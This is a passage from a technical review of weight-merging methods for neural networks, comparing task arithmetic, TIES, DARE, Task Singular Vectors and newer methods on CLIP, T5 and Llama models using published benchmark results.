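| TIES, tuned | 66.4 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Task arithmetic, default | – | 73.2 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 83.3 |
| TIES, default | – | 69.7 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 86.0 |

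With tuning, TIES beat task arithmetic by 0.7 to 3.6 points but still fell 5 to 17 points short of the specialists. It also beat task arithmetic on six language tasks that none of the T5 specialists had trained on, scoring 40.4% to 32.3% with T5-Large.

Without validation data, the results were less consistent. TIES was 12 points ahead on the smaller CLIP model, but most of that lead came from a poor default for task arithmetic, which gained almost 10 points once tuned. On T5-Base, TIES scored 69.7, below plain addition's 73.2. The appendix gives task-by-task scores for addition that average 73.9, which would make the gap larger. Yadav and colleagues had chosen the defaults for TIES on the (IA)³ models, and these evidently didn't suit T5-Base, where tuning TIES added 4.2 points.

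Still, TIES is easier to tune. In another test on T5, its accuracy stayed between 68% and 75% across the λ values the team tried, while task arithmetic's ranged from 55% to 75%. The best λ for TIES also changed less with the number of models. For T5-Large, the best value for task arithmetic fell from about 1 for two tasks to 0.5 for seven, because a sum grows as vectors are added. TIES takes a mean, and its best λ was usually between 1.2 and 2 regardless of the number of tasks. This range may not carry over to newer language models, since *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy fell steadily as λ rose from 0.1 to 1.9.

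### Which step does the work?

To find out how much each part of the method contributes, Yadav and colleagues removed one at a time and measured the validation score:

| Version | T5-Base | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| Without trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| Without electing signs | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| With trimmed zeros included in the mean | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| With λ fixed at 1 | 72.0 | 65.5 |

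Sign election, the step that TIES is known for, added 1.4 points on T5-Base and 1.1 on the (IA)³ models. The changes in the last two rows had larger effects, and both concern the size of the merged vector. Including the zeros shrinks the vector, and fixing λ at 1 means its size can't be corrected. So a good part of the benefit of TIES may come from making the weight changes large enough.

In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) got a similar result with a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned it on a general dataset, then trained four specialists from the same starting weights, each with extra data for one skill, such as ignoring instructions planted in a text. They subtracted the general model's weights from each specialist's, merged the four differences, and measured how much of the specialists' advantage over the general model remained after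 merging.

| Merge | Advantage kept | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average (sum with λ = 0.25) | 52% | +1.7 points |
| Sum with λ = 0.5 | 75% | +1.1 |
| Sum with λ = 1 | 42% | −9.0 |
| Trimming only | 31% | +0.5 |
| Sign election only | 59% | +1.9 |
| TIES, default settings | 64% | +1.5 |
| TIES, best settings tried | 76% | +1.1 |

TIES easily beat a sum whose λ was not chosen carefully, but a sum with a well-chosen λ matched the best version of TIES. Khan and colleagues chose the best λ and the best TIES settings on the test questions, which makes both methods look better than they should. Most of the percentages are also uncertain by about 12 points either way. Joint training was clearly better than any merge, reaching 116 to 120% of the advantage, perhaps because the extra data for one skill also helped with others.

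### The oracle-sign test

Electing signs by magnitude may add only a point or so, but better signs could add much more. Yadav and colleagues tested this by training one (IA)³ model on all eleven tasks together and using the signs of its task vector in place of the elected ones. They still took the sizes of the changes from the specialist models, each fine-tuned on one task. The merged model's score rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the 73.1% from joint training and slightly above the specialists' 71.4%.

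One bit of information per entry was therefore enough to close most of the gap. But besides resolving sign conflicts, the oracle also removes changes that have the same sign in every specialist, under the disjoint-mean formula, if the jointly trained model moved the other way. Some of the gain may have come from removing them, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The test isn't a practical method, because anyone who has the jointly trained model has no need to merge. Yadav and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the signs by training a joint model on just 32 examples per task. When they started this training from the average of the specialists, using the resulting signs raised the merged score to 67.7%, while the joint model itself scored only 65.2%. When they started from scratch, the signs hardly helped, and the merged score was 66.5%.

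These results come from (IA)³ models, which have far fewer trainable parameters than a fully fine-tuned network. Full fine-tuning can involve billions of weights and many equally good solutions, so the signs from one joint training run might be less useful for merging specialist models whose training reached different solutions.

### DARE: dropping changes at random

TIES keeps the largest changes on the theory that the rest are redundant. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, took redundancy further with a method called DARE, for "drop and rescale". It goes through the task vector and, with a chosen probability p, sets each entry to zero, whatever its size. It divides the entries that remain by 1 − p:

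τ̂i = 0 with probability p
τ̂i = τi / (1 − p) with probability 1 − p

If p = 0.9, nine in ten changes disappear and the rest become ten times as large. The expected value of each entry is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × τi / (1 − p) = τi

so the method leaves the output of a linear layer unchanged on average. A layer adds up thousands of small contributions, and the errors from dropping some and enlarging others largely cancel.

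DARE is used in merging to reduce the overlap between task vectors. If two vectors each keep a random tenth of their entries, only about 1% of the weights will have a change from both, so there are few places where signs can conflict.

Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuned language models usually tolerated losing 90% of their weight changes. A maths model with 70 billion weights did well even without 99% of them, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed at that level. Without rescaling, performance dropped noticeably when only 30 or 40% of the changes were removed.

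DARE also beat keeping the largest changes in most of their tests, especially at high drop rates. This suggests that small changes matter together even if none matters much alone, which casts doubt on the idea behind trimming. Keeping the largest changes removes all the small ones, whereas DARE keeps a random sample and scales it up to compensate for the changes it drops. The (IA)³ models that Yadav and colleagues trimmed to 20% may have had fewer small changes that mattered.

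DARE works poorly when the weight changes are large. Yu and colleagues took a programming model made from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with a lot of extra training on code. They subtracted the Llama 2 weights from the model's weights, which gave a task vector with many entries above 0.01, compared with less than 0.002 for most fine-tuned models. When they dropped only 10% of these entries, the model's score on a programming test fell from 63% to zero.

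Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, explain why. An error that is zero on average can still be large in any particular case, and DARE makes its random choice only once. The variance of a rescaled entry is

τi² × p / (1 − p)

which is 9 times the squared change when p = 0.9 and 99 times when p = 0.99. Deng and colleagues suggest dividing by a number q somewhat larger than 1 − p, which makes the output slightly wrong on average but much less noisy. At p = 0.99 with BERT, ordinary DARE multiplies the remaining entries by 100. On a test of judging whether reviews are positive, this reduced accuracy from 90% to 51%, about the same as guessing. Multiplying them by roughly 30 instead gave 86%.

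It is much less clear that DARE reduces interference. Rescaling keeps each entry's expected value the same, so the expected sum of several vectors is also unchanged, and opposite changes still cancel on average. Khan and colleagues saw no benefit when they applied DARE to the sum that had lowered their model's general accuracy by 9.0 points. With DARE, the loss was 9.6 points at p = 0.5 and 9.5 at p = 0.9.

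TIES has more to gain from DARE, because its outcome depends on which entries meet at the same weight. Yu and colleagues merged a Llama 2 model trained to follow instructions with another trained for maths. On a set of school maths problems, the merged models had these scores, in per cent:

| Merging method | Without DARE | With DARE |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| TIES | 15.8 | 36.2 |

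The maths model alone scored 64.2% and the instruction model 2.2%. TIES therefore lost most of the maths skill, although it kept the ability to follow instructions, and DARE recovered only part of it. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to trimming, which they say discards useful changes. It is also possible that the instruction model's changes were larger and so determined most of the signs. Random dropping would then help because many of the maths changes would no longer conflict with an instruction change.

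### Is a larger total a good reason to overrule a task?

Deciding by magnitude needs no data and takes almost no computation. Fine-tuning moves a weight a long way when the training examples keep pushing it in the same direction, so the size of the change is a rough sign of its importance. The flipping experiment supports this, at least for (IA)³ models. When a task loses the vote on a weight under TIES, a plain sum would also have moved that weight in the direction opposite to the one the task favored.

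Unlike the TIES result, a sum reflects how nearly the positive and negative changes cancel. Suppose one model changes a weight by 0.9 and two others change it by −0.4 each. The total is 0.1, so TIES uses the full 0.9, although two of the three models moved the other way. If the two negative changes were −0.5 instead, the total would be −0.1 and TIES would use −0.5. Changing two inputs by 0.1 each therefore moves the TIES result by 1.4, while the plain mean only goes from 0.03 to −0.03.

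Size also depends on the training settings. A model trained at a higher learning rate can have a long task vector that outvotes the others on most weights. Rescaling the vectors to a similar length before the vote would reduce this advantage.

Much of a weight change can also be noise. Khan and colleagues trained two of their specialist recipes several times with different random seeds, each time subtracting a general model trained with the same seed. Even within one recipe, the resulting vectors were almost orthogonal. They estimate that only about 3% of a specialist vector's squared length came from the recipe and the rest from the randomness of training. The recipe's share is probably larger when one subtracts the base model, because subtracting another fine-tuned model adds that model's noise. Still, if noise accounts for much of a vector's size, it can determine many of the sign votes.

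Nor is the number of sign conflicts a good guide to how much damage a merge will do. Khan and colleagues point out that, for two random vectors with normally distributed entries and cosine similarity c, the expected share of matching signs is

1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

The formula gives 50% sign agreement for orthogonal vectors, so we would expect the nearly orthogonal task vectors that Ilharco and colleagues merged with little loss to disagree in sign on almost half of their weights. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the formula predicted 65.0% agreement and they measured 66.5%.

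It also fits the results in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026). McClendon trained one model on easy tasks in a set of simulated apps and another on harder ones. Their task vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.06, for which the formula gives 51.9% sign agreement, matching what McClendon measured. With two models, TIES resolves every conflict by keeping the larger change, which McClendon calls an "arbitrary magnitude-based selection" when signs agree no more often than chance. The TIES merge completed 14.3% of the test tasks and a jointly trained model completed 16.1%, but with only 168 tasks this difference could easily be luck.

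Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, tested whether sign conflicts predict a bad merge. They merged all 28 pairs of eight language specialists with five methods. The share of conflicting signs did not significantly predict the loss of performance for any method, including TIES, and neither did a measure that accounted for the size of the conflicting changes. The distance between the two models' internal representations of the same text significantly predicted the loss for every method except DARE. With 28 pairs, the test could have missed a moderate effect of sign conflicts. But Zhou and colleagues also found that the distances and angles between task vectors added little to their predictions once they included the measures of gradients and overlap.

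A sign conflict can be harmless. Suppose a network has two weights and outputs w1x1 + w2x2, where task A's input is always (2, 1) and task B's is always (1, −2). Fine-tuning gives the task vectors A = (2, 1) and B = (1, −2), which have opposite signs on the second weight.

| Change to the weights | Effect on A's input | Effect on B's input |
|---|---|---|
| A alone: (2, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| B alone: (1, −2) | 0 | 5 |
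| Sum: (3, −1) | 5 | 5 |
| TIES without trimming: (1.5, −2) | 1 | 5.5 |

The plain sum keeps both effects in full. Vector B lowers the output for A's input by 2 through the second weight but raises it by 2 through the first, so the two cancel. TIES discards A's change to the second weight, which leaves A with a fifth of its effect. Changing λ can't fix this, because it scales both effects equally.

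In this example, whether the tasks interfere depends on the directions of the whole vectors, which a vote on one weight at a time can't take into account. However, a linear network is the best case for a plain sum, and TIES did beat tuned addition by a few points on CLIP and T5.

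## Do methods that separate overlapping directions merge better?

TIES and DARE treat a model's weights as one long list. But most of a transformer's weights belong to matrices, and a matrix acts on a whole input vector at once. Two tasks can therefore interfere in ways that you can't detect by comparing individual weights.

Suppose that two fine-tuning runs change the same 2 × 2 weight matrix like this, with a semicolon between the rows:

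ΔA = [1, 0; 0, 1]
ΔB = [0, 1; 1, 0]

The runs changed different weights, so the task vectors are orthogonal and have no sign conflicts. For the input (1, −1), change A adds (1, −1) to the layer's output and change B adds (−1, 1), so the two cancel when merged. For the input (1, 1), each change adds (1, 1), so the merged layer adds (2, 2), twice what either change adds alone. TIES without trimming would produce the same merged matrix as addition, because there are no sign conflicts to resolve.

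### Splitting a matrix into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) reveals such clashes. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ (the singular value). Each part takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by σ, and adds the result to the output along u. Within one matrix, the input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions.

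For example, the matrix [2, 1; 1, 2] triples any input along (1, 1) and leaves any input along (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Keeping only the stronger part gives [1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5], the closest approximation to the original with a single part.

### Task Singular Vectors

Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2024), in *Task Singular Vectors*, built a merging method on this decomposition. For T tasks, it does the following in every layer that has a weight matrix:

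1. Split. Take the change that fine-tuning made for each task and write it as Δ = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are the output directions, the columns of V are the input directions, and Σ holds the singular values.
2. Truncate. Keep the strongest 1/T of each task's parts and drop the rest.
3. Measure the overlap. Place the output directions of all tasks side by side in one large matrix U, and the input directions in another, V. The entries of UᵀU are the dot products of every pair of output directions. If no two directions overlapped, UᵀU would equal the identity matrix I, and so would VᵀV.
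4. Decorrelate. Replace U with the nearest matrix whose columns are at right angles and have length 1, and do the same for V. If the SVD of U is PDQᵀ, the nearest such matrix is PQᵀ.
5. Merge. Multiply the new U, the old Σ and the new Vᵀ together, scale the result by α and add it to the base weights.

Decorrelation makes the directions perpendicular and spreads the adjustment evenly among them. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are 53 degrees apart, and the method turns each about 18 degrees outward, to (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). A simpler procedure would leave the first direction alone and turn the second by 37 degrees, but the result would depend on which task came first.

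Truncation makes this possible. A space with n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to each other, so eight tasks sharing it equally can keep at most n/8 directions each. Dropping the rest does little harm, because a few strong parts account for most of what fine-tuning does in these models. When Gargiulo and colleagues kept only 3% of each task's parts on 20 image tasks, the separate models lost 1.5% of their accuracy on average.

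They tested the two operations separately on ViT-B/32, the smallest CLIP model. These are the normalized accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 76.5 | 72.1 | 66.8 |
| Truncation only | 75.2 | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| Decorrelation only | 82.6 | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| Both | 92.3 | 87.9 | 84.3 |

Truncation alone gives slightly worse results than using neither step, but it more than doubles the gain from decorrelation. Without truncation, decorrelation has to change the directions a lot to separate them.

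The full results, this time in plain accuracy, are far better than anything TIES achieved on the same kind of test:

| Model and method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32: base model | 48.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| ViT-B/32: plain addition | 70.8 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| ViT-B/32: Task Singular Vectors | 85.9 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| ViT-B/32: separate specialists | 92.8 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| ViT-L/14: base model | 64.7 | 68.2 | 65.2 |
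| ViT-L/14: plain addition | 84.9 | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| ViT-L/14: Task Singular Vectors | 93.0 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| ViT-L/14: separate specialists | 95.8 | 94.3 | 94.7 |

With 20 tasks on the smaller model, plain addition kept only about an eighth of the improvement from fine-tuning, while Task Singular Vectors kept about 60%. Task Singular Vectors also needed almost no tuning. Its best coefficient α was always close to 1 across 17 sets of eight tasks, whereas the best coefficient for plain addition depends on the number of tasks.

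### Is overlap itself the problem?

Gargiulo and colleagues summarise the overlap in one score, the sum of the absolute values of all entries in

(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)

If each of two tasks has a single part, the score is |a × b| × (σA + σB), where a is the dot product of their output directions and b that of their input directions. The score therefore picks out tasks that change the same output for the same input. It is zero when the output directions are at right angles, even if A's change responds strongly to B's inputs.

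The cosine similarity of whole task vectors also depends on the products a × b, but positive and negative products can cancel. In the opening example, the two changes agree along (1, 1) and oppose each other along (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is zero. This is another reason not to read much into the near-orthogonality that Ilharco and colleagues observed.

Because the score uses absolute values, it can't distinguish tasks that oppose each other from tasks that need similar changes. Zhou and colleagues had found that pairs of models merged better when their strongest directions overlapped, which is hard to explain if overlap is always harmful. Two tasks that both involve reading digits may well benefit from a shared direction, and decorrelation removes that overlap too. Decorrelation could still help overall, because a direction that many tasks share grows with every vector added until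 it is much larger than the directions that only one task needs.

A task's directions seem to matter more than their relative strengths. In *DC-Merge* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues took LoRA updates for the eight CLIP tasks and replaced all the singular values in each update with their mean, which made its directions equally strong. Seven of the eight models kept at least 96% of their accuracy on their own task, and the eighth kept 87%. The models also did better on most of the other tasks than before. When the researchers disturbed the directions instead, accuracy on the model's own task fell.

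DC-Merge first evens out the singular values within each task vector. It then builds a set of orthogonal directions that covers all the tasks, rewrites each vector in terms of these directions, and merges the rewritten vectors by addition or TIES. Each task has its own block in the new coordinates, and DC-Merge sets everything outside the blocks to zero before converting back to the original coordinates.

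With eight tasks and LoRA models based on ViT-B/32, plain addition gave a normalized accuracy of 61.7%. Including only the first step raised this to 69.1%, including only the shared directions raised it to 68.1%, and including both raised it to 73.8%. Separating the directions therefore accounts for only part of the benefit, and keeping strong parts from dominating weak ones is about as useful.

On fully fine-tuned models, DC-Merge improved on Task Singular Vectors by 1.2 points with eight tasks and 3.5 points with 20. LoRA models remain harder to merge. With eight tasks on ViT-B/32, the base model averaged 48.3% and the individually fine-tuned LoRA models 87.8%. Plain addition reached 52.8%, Task Singular Vectors 58.9% and DC-Merge 64.2%, so even DC-Merge lost about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that rotation damages a LoRA update more because it has few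 directions, while a full update has spare ones.

### Using the task vector in place of data

Ideally, we would test a merged layer by running each task's inputs through it and comparing the outputs with those of the model fine-tuned on that task. People who merge downloaded models usually don't have those inputs. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, argue that the task vector already contains an approximation of them.

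At each training step, gradient descent changes the weights leading into a unit by

−η × (how fast the loss rises with the unit's output) × (the layer's input)

where η is the learning rate. The total change is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs the layer received in training. If each example gives the layer nearly the same input from start to finish, the rows of the task's weight change are approximately combinations of the task's inputs. Cheng and colleagues' method, WUDI, uses these rows as stand-ins. For each layer it looks for the merged change M that minimises the total over all tasks of

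‖(M − Δi) Δiᵀ‖² / ‖Δi‖²

where Δi is the change for task i. It starts from the plain sum and improves it by gradient descent, with no data and no scaling coefficient.

Suppose a layer has a single output and the task vectors are A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8). Each vector, used as an input, should change the output by 1. The plain sum, (1.6, 0.8), changes it by 1.6 for both inputs, because each task also receives some of the other's change. WUDI would choose (1, 0.5), which gives 1 for both. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, −2) from the previous section don't overlap, so WUDI would keep their plain sum, whereas TIES damaged task A.

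WUDI's weak point is its assumption that each layer's inputs stay the same during fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning changed the direction of most layers' inputs by less than 0.4, measured as one minus the cosine similarity. But 0.4 is a turn of 53 degrees, so in some layers the update may represent the inputs only very roughly. Cheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.9% over other methods that need no data. But in the LoRA comparison by Zhang and colleagues, WUDI reached only 55.3% with eight tasks on ViT-B/32, 2.5 points above plain addition and 3.7 below Task Singular Vectors. Perhaps a LoRA update has too few directions to represent a task's inputs well.

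### Changing the models before merging

All of these methods take the task vectors as they are. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not to Interfere*, instead retrain each specialist briefly so that its vector does less to other tasks. Their method, Resolving Interference, minimises the sum of two distances:

- on inputs from the specialist's own task, the distance between the new model's predictions and the original specialist's;
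- on inputs from the other tasks, the distance between the new model's predictions and the base model's.

This resembles the proxy penalty of Liu and colleagues, but it starts from a finished model, so it also works on models that someone else trained. It needs example inputs from each task, but not the correct answers.

In one experiment, Ramesh and colleagues took a CLIP model that recognised house numbers with 97.6% accuracy. They kept its own task vector at full strength and added the vectors of seven other tasks, and accuracy fell to 41.0%. When they instead added retrained versions of the seven vectors, accuracy fell only to 94.9%.

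Retraining improved nearly every merging method tested. For Task Singular Vectors on ViT-B/32, it raised accuracy from 85.7% to 88.9% with eight tasks and from 76.6% to 82.1% with 20. These results used the test images without their labels, which gives the method a small advantage it wouldn't have in practice. In a separate eight-task test with α fixed at 1, retraining gave a gain of 3.3 points with test images, 2.6 with validation images, and 1.6 with ImageNet images, which come from none of the tasks.

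### A test on public language models

Most of this evidence comes from CLIP. In *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) asked whether such methods also work on assorted language models. They revised the study for a journal in 2026 as *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*.

They used four base models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. For each, they downloaded 12 fine-tuned versions from Hugging Face. They merged 15 random selections each of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 versions, and also merged all 12. They scored every merged model on 16 standard benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning.

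Model Stock moves the base model part of the way towards the average of the fine-tuned models. It moves the base model less when the fine-tuned models differ more. Iso-C adds the task vectors and replaces the singular values of each summed matrix with their mean. Subspace Boosting raises the weakest singular values of a merged matrix to a minimum level. The researchers combined it with both task arithmetic and TIES.

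The table gives the change in average accuracy from the base model, in percentage points, averaged over the four base models:

| Method | 2 merged | 6 merged | 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
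| Task Singular Vectors | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic slightly beat the base model in every merge of six or more models, even though most of the models being merged were weaker than the base. Three-quarters of the downloaded models were worse than their base model, and the average across all of them was 1.1 points lower. Task Singular Vectors and Iso-C, however, got worse as the number of models grew. With all 12, neither beat the base model in any of the four families.

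Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best single fine-tuned model in three of the four families. This result is harder to rely on, because the same table lists 9 of the 12 individual Qwen3 4B models as better than the one they call the best. In the fourth family, Llama 3.1 8B, the model they call the best was 2.1 points above the base model, and no merge of more than two models beat it.

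### How much of the ranking is scale?

A merging method sets both the direction and the distance the weights move, and this comparison doesn't separate the two. Hitit and colleagues' version of task arithmetic averages the vectors, which with 12 models is the same as summing them with λ = 1/12, a very low setting. When they summed the vectors without averaging, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose.

Task Singular Vectors and Iso-C usually moved the weights 100 to more than 300 units from the base model, while the other methods generally stayed within 50. Iso-C must have started from a much larger update than task arithmetic did, presumably the sum of the task vectors instead of their average, because flattening the singular values can't increase the distance. The distance depends on the sum of the squared singular values, and replacing numbers with their mean never increases the sum of their squares.

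The choice of λ can determine whether merging raises or lowers accuracy. In the 2025 version of the study, merging 12 models with TIES lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on average, and by 8.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. For the journal version, the researchers set λ to 0.1, and TIES raised average accuracy by 0.13 points. With Subspace Boosting, a loss of 8.7 points became a gain of 0.36. They report no similar search for Task Singular Vectors or Iso-C, which they ran with λ = 1.

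A smaller coefficient would probably have brought those two methods back to the base model's level too. But any method can match the base model by hardly changing it, and it is unclear whether they would then have beaten averaging. The results do show that α = 1, the setting that made Task Singular Vectors convenient for CLIP, isn't a safe choice for a random collection of language models.

The difference in benchmarks is another reason for caution. Gargiulo and colleagues tested each merged model on the tasks its specialists had learned, while Hitit and colleagues tested general ability, whatever the specialists had learned. One of their Llama models controls a smart home, and preserving that skill perfectly would not raise a merged model's score on a science quiz. Their results are strong evidence about how to get a better general model by merging randomly chosen specialists, but weaker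 evidence about how to keep each specialist's skill.

### Why the vision results may not carry over

Another reason to expect language models to behave differently is how the models were made. One team trained all the CLIP specialists in the same way, each on one clearly defined task. The downloaded language models had different makers, data and training settings, and their aims sometimes conflicted. For example, the Llama 3.2 collection contains one model trained for safety and another modified to stop refusing requests, and no set of directions can preserve both behaviors.

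Some of the models may also share more than their base. Most pairs of task vectors had a cosine similarity near zero, but two pairs of Llama 3.1 models reached 0.44 and 0.52, which suggests common training data or a common ancestor. Decorrelation would treat what they share as interference and separate it. Hitit and colleagues similarly argue that the newer methods assume each task has its own coherent set of directions, which random checkpoints lack.

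The inputs differ too. In the vision tests, researchers merge only the part of CLIP that processes images and keep a separate list of possible labels for each task. The tester chooses the list, so the model doesn't have to determine whether an image belongs to the traffic sign task or the texture task. A merged language model uses one vocabulary for all tasks and has to infer from the text which skill to use. Many language tasks also share the same kinds of input, such as ordinary requests in English.

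Language models often have to write long answers, where one early mistake can spoil the rest, while a classifier only has to rank the right label first. This difference can't explain the losses in Hitit and colleagues' study, which used multiple-choice benchmarks, but it might matter elsewhere. When Ramesh and colleagues merged five Llama 3.1 specialists, the score for following precise instructions, such as a required format, fell from 60.8% to between 18% and 49%, depending on the method. However, scores for writing code and solving maths problems, which also require written answers, hardly fell.

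### The case for the newer methods

Ramesh and colleagues' experiment is also the best reply on behalf of the newer methods. Their specialists had distinct roles: following instructions, writing code, solving maths problems, safety and multilingual reasoning. All came from the makers of *MergeBench*, a benchmark for merging, and Ramesh and colleagues tuned the settings of each merging method. They did this for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion. The average scores over the five skills were:

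| Method | Llama | Llama, retrained first | Gemma | Gemma, retrained first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 66.5 | – | 68.6 | – |
| Plain addition | 65.1 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| TIES | 64.7 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Task Singular Vectors | 66.0 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 72.1 |

With well-separated skills and a tuned scale, Task Singular Vectors beat plain addition by 0.9 points on Llama and 2.2 on Gemma. These gains are much smaller than the 15 points the method added on CLIP with eight tasks. Part of the reason is that plain addition had already nearly matched the specialists on the language models, so little interference was left to remove.

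Hitit and colleagues' own results fit this reply in one respect. Five of their 12 Llama 3.2 models were the *MergeBench* specialists for the same five skills. Merging all 12 with Task Singular Vectors lowered the score by only 0.3 points in that family, compared with 2.0 to 3.8 in the other three families. Fine-tuning also changed the weights less in that family, so the size of the changes may again partly explain the difference. In a separate test with three maths and three medical models, merging all six worked nearly as well in each field as merging only that field's three. This was true of most methods, including plain averaging, on both sizes of Qwen3.

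Retraining the specialists first made more difference than the choice of merging method. It improved plain addition by 1.8 points on Llama and 2.8 on Gemma, and afterwards the three methods were within 0.7 points of each other on Llama and 0.2 on Gemma. Even simple addition works well if each vector doesn't change the model's behavior on the other tasks' inputs, as the theory of weight disentanglement predicts. The retraining requires sample inputs for every skill, labeled by skill. Like the proxy penalty, Resolving Interference would probably weaken a disposition meant to show on every input.

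## How additive is a merged model when its behaviour is measured directly?

Most of the evidence so far comes from benchmarks, which can't establish whether the effects of two task vectors add up. A benchmark score misses any change that leaves the top answer the same, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, if merging makes a model fail ten questions it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, its score stays the same.

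Researchers who compress language models, for example by rounding or deleting weights, have the same problem. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls such reversals "flips", and distinguishes measures of capability, such as accuracy, from measures of the distance between two models' outputs. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes two compressed versions of Google's Gemma 3 that were equally far from the original on a set of maths problems and had nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy while the other gained 4.8. A distance measure therefore can't show whether a merged model performs well, but it is the right kind of measure for additivity, which is a question about outputs.

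### The four-model comparison

A direct test of additivity needs four models: the base model, the base with vector A, the base with vector B, and the base with both. Medical researchers use the same design to test two treatments in one trial. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define the interaction between two treatments as

rate with both − rate with A alone − rate with B alone + rate with neither

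where each rate is the share of patients who have a given outcome. The result is zero if the effects add exactly. They give similar formulas for multiplying rates and for multiplying odds, and warn that if there is no interaction on one scale, there will be one on another.

Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, made this comparison with benchmark scores. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion weights on maths problems and, separately, on programming. They then tested it on word problems with awkwardly large numbers, which it had to solve by writing a short Python program. The base model solved 5.9% of the problems, the programming model 8.0%, the maths model 14.2% and the merged model 21.1%. Prabhakar and colleagues call this improvement "super-linear", but the size of the surplus depends on the scale:

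| How the two effects combine | Predicted score | Surplus in the merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Add the percentage points | 16.3% | 4.8 points |
| Multiply the odds | 18.7% | 2.4 points |
| Multiply the success rates | 19.3% | 1.8 points |

With 1,319 problems, the two smaller surpluses could be due to chance.

Prabhakar and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on the scale. They reason that the two single-skill models together solved at most about 16% of the problems, so the merged model must have solved at least 5% that neither of them could. But this assumes that both fine-tuned models could still solve every problem the base model could. If they couldn't, they might together have solved up to 22%, and the merged model need not have solved anything new. Settling this would require comparing which problems each of the four models solved, because the totals alone aren't enough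 to tell.

The team trained a separate coefficient for each vector in every layer rather than simply adding the vectors. This worked better than fixing all the coefficients at 0.5 and may explain some of the surplus.

### Features that nearly average

Other researchers have looked for additivity inside the network. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, studied features, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. (This is a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who tried to predict which CLIP models would merge well.) If two models come from the same pretrained model, they found, the features of a blend of the two are close to the same blend of their features. They call this Cross-Task Linearity:

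features(αθA + (1 − α)θB) ≈ α × features(θA) + (1 − α) × features(θB)

Here θA and θB are the weights of the two fine-tuned models, α is any number from 0 to 1, and the relation should hold at every layer. The researchers checked it in small image networks and in fine-tuned CLIP and T5 models from earlier merging studies. The blended model's features had nearly the same direction and length as the blend of the two models' features.

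The researchers also tested whether an average of two models' features is usable. They added each of two task vectors to its own copy of CLIP, averaged the copies' features partway through the network, and fed the average into the remaining layers of the unedited model. This hybrid could do both tasks, whereas features from one copy supported only that copy's task. The same linearity could explain negation. If the base model's features lie halfway between those of θ0 + λτ and θ0 − λτ, then subtracting the vector changes the features by the same amount as adding it, in the opposite direction. The researchers confirmed this at λ = 0.4.

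Pretraining seems to be the cause, as it was for weight disentanglement. In a small image network, the relation became more exact with longer pretraining and with fine-tuning data that resembled the pretraining data. The length of fine-tuning mattered less, and so did the similarity of the two tasks. Zhou, Chen and colleagues also proved that the error is at most

α(1 − α)/2 × (curvature) × (distance between θA and θB)²

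plus smaller terms, so halving the distance between two models cuts this bound to a quarter.

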